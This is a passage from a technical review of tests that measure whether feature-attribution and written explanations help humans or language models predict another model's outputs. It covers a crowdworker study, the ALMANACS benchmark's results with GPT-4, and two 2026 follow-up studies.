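They also tried the test on 30 crowdworkers, who saw 40 explained reviews and predicted the teacher's output on 20 others. Accuracy was 68% with LIME, 69% with attention weights and 75% with random words, and none of the differences was significant. The experiment was too small to prove that people and student models disagree, but it gives no evidence that they agree. Even so, *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) and Sun both cite this work as showing that a model can stand in for human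 understanding. In Sun's version, the student also receives explanations of the test texts, which again risks revealing the label.

### ALMANACS

A large language model can act as the simulated user without being trained for the task, because it can read examples and explanations in its prompt. In ALMANACS, GPT-4 predicts how two smaller language models will answer yes-or-no questions. The smaller models are a version of Flan-Alpaca with 3 billion parameters and Vicuna with 7 billion.

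The questions cover 12 topics, including moral dilemmas, hiring decisions and power seeking. Most have no agreed answer, so GPT-4 cannot succeed just by knowing the right answer, and an explanation cannot seem useful just because it teaches the subject.

Each topic has 15 templates with five blanks, and each blank has 15 possible phrases. In one template, a doctor can save either a group of patients or a single patient, and the blanks cover who the patients are and what each choice might lead to. The training questions use only some of the phrases, while the test questions include new phrases as well as new combinations of familiar ones. Mills and colleagues did this to prevent GPT-4 from succeeding just by finding a nearly identical training question. They also kept the templates on which a simple logistic regression predicted the models least accurately.

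For each test question, GPT-4 receives the ten most similar training questions from the same template, each with the model's probability of answering "yes" and an explanation. It then estimates that probability for the test question, which comes without an explanation. For Integrated Gradients, the explanation is a list of the 25 tokens with the largest absolute scores and an instruction to pay attention to them. In the control condition, GPT-4 receives the same ten examples without explanations.

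The main score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the model's probability of "yes" is p and GPT-4 predicts q, the divergence is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

It is 0 for a perfect prediction and grows as the prediction gets worse. For example, predicting 0.6 when the true probability is 0.8 gives about 0.09. These are the averages over all topics:

| Method | 3-billion model | 7-billion model |
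|---|---|---|
| Always predict the training average | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Logistic regression | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4, no explanations | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4, Integrated Gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4, attention weights | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4, the model's own written reasons | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4, a similar question with a different answer | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Mills and colleagues conclude that no method reliably improved on the control. With Integrated Gradients, GPT-4's predictions for the smaller model were better than the control's on five topics and worse on four. For the larger model, they were better on three and worse on eight. Most of these differences were only 0.01 or 0.02. The researchers did not test LIME.

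The format of the explanations may have hidden useful information. Taking absolute values removes the sign, so the explanations did not show GPT-4 whether a token had pushed the model towards "yes" or "no". The example in the paper includes "would", "choose", a question mark and fragments of words. Words like these belong to the fixed part of the template shared by all ten examples, so they cannot explain why the model's answers differed. The null result therefore applies to this way of presenting Integrated Gradients, and a list of signed scores for the five phrases might have worked better.

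### Whether GPT-4 was a fair judge

The result would mean little if GPT-4 could not use even a good explanation. To check whether it could, Mills and colleagues built an artificial model, so they knew which explanations of it were true. The model gives each of the five phrases a number, adds the numbers up with fixed weights and converts the sum to a probability.

GPT-4's predictions of this model had a divergence of 0.54 without an explanation, 0.30 with a rough description of which blanks mattered most and in which direction, and 0.16 with the exact weights. GPT-4 could therefore use an accurate description of a model's general behaviour. This doesn't show that it could infer the same behaviour from ten lists of tokens, which is much harder.

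GPT-4 also did not always use the exact weights correctly. In a worked example in the paper, it got a negative sum, which should give a probability below 0.5, but it dropped a minus sign and answered 0.775. The correct probability from the numbers it used is about 0.24. A predictor that is better at arithmetic might have gained even more from the weights.

The researchers also compared GPT-4 with the ten hired workers on 375 questions about the 3-billion-parameter model, drawn from five topics. Overall, neither GPT-4 nor the workers did clearly better with any explanation than with the control. On hiring decisions, however, some explanations, including the lists of high-scoring tokens, helped the workers but not GPT-4. GPT-4 predicted better than the workers on almost every topic. Mills and colleagues therefore think ALMANACS is more likely to miss a real benefit to people than to report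 a false one.

GPT-3.5-Turbo is a weaker predictor than GPT-4, so it has more room to improve. On three topics, Integrated Gradients explanations reduced its average divergence for the smaller model from 0.18 to 0.15, but GPT-4 reached 0.11 without explanations.

### Tests from 2026

Two tests from 2026 use newer predictors, but neither repeats ALMANACS with Integrated Gradients, so neither contradicts its null result for that method. They do show that other explanations can help a language model under other conditions.

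To test LIME, Poché and colleagues extended *ConSim* (2025), a test of explanations that describe a classifier in terms of general concepts, to cover word scores and written reasons. The predictor is given LIME's scores only for the texts it studies first, and the classifier mislabels half of the texts in the test. Unlike the questions in ALMANACS, these texts have correct labels, such as the sentiment of a film review or the profession of the person in a biography.

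With Qwen-3.5-9B as the predictor, adding LIME scores to the examples gave a small but statistically significant improvement. Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4 also showed small gains from explanations, but Llama-3.1-8B did worse with them. The researchers had chosen LIME to represent word-scoring methods because of its results with Qwen, so its gain with that predictor may be slightly overstated.

The researchers suspect that the predictors mostly solved the classification task themselves. On IMDB, the predictions matched the true labels almost 100% of the time, regardless of the prompt. On several other datasets, predictors that saw only the task and the class names agreed with the classifier on more than 70% of the texts. Explanations made the clearest difference when the labels were hard to tell apart, such as "anger" and "annoyance". Explicitly telling the predictor to simulate the classifier generally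 made its predictions worse.

Replacing the class names with labels like "Class_1" stops the predictor from solving the task directly, but an explanation can then help just by revealing which class each label stands for. Poché and colleagues added a fake explanation method that did only this, and it beat every real concept-based method they tested. Word scores could also reveal what the labels mean. If "teeth" and "dentistry" score highly for Class_1, the predictor can guess that it means "dentist" without learning how the classifier decides.

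*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used GPT-5-mini, a much newer model than the GPT-4 in ALMANACS, to predict the answers of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-5-mini received a passage, a question and the model's answer, then predicted the same model's answer to another question about that passage, both with and without an explanation of the first answer. The word and sentence scores used in explanations came from the multi-level method of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, which is related to LIME.

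| Explanation of the first answer | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scored word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Highest-scored sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Reasons given after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

The figures are changes in the percentage of answers that GPT-5-mini predicted exactly. Showing it the highest-scored word did not help, and showing the top three words helped only slightly. Showing the highest-scored sentence helped a lot, so a stronger predictor can benefit from importance scores if they point to a large enough piece of text. When DeepSeek-R1 predicted Llama-3-8B's answers, step-by-step reasoning was again the most useful explanation, and sentences were the most useful form of importance scores.

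Much of the benefit of one model's step-by-step reasoning carried over to predicting other models' answers. When Hong and Roth gave Llama's reasoning to GPT-5-mini and asked it to predict the other two models' answers, the average gain was still 18.2 points, about three quarters of the gain in predicting Llama's own answers. In one of their examples, the reasoning includes a statement that the passage does not mention the office that the new question asks about. A predictor can almost read the answer to the new question from such an explanation, so it can do better without learning anything about how the model works.
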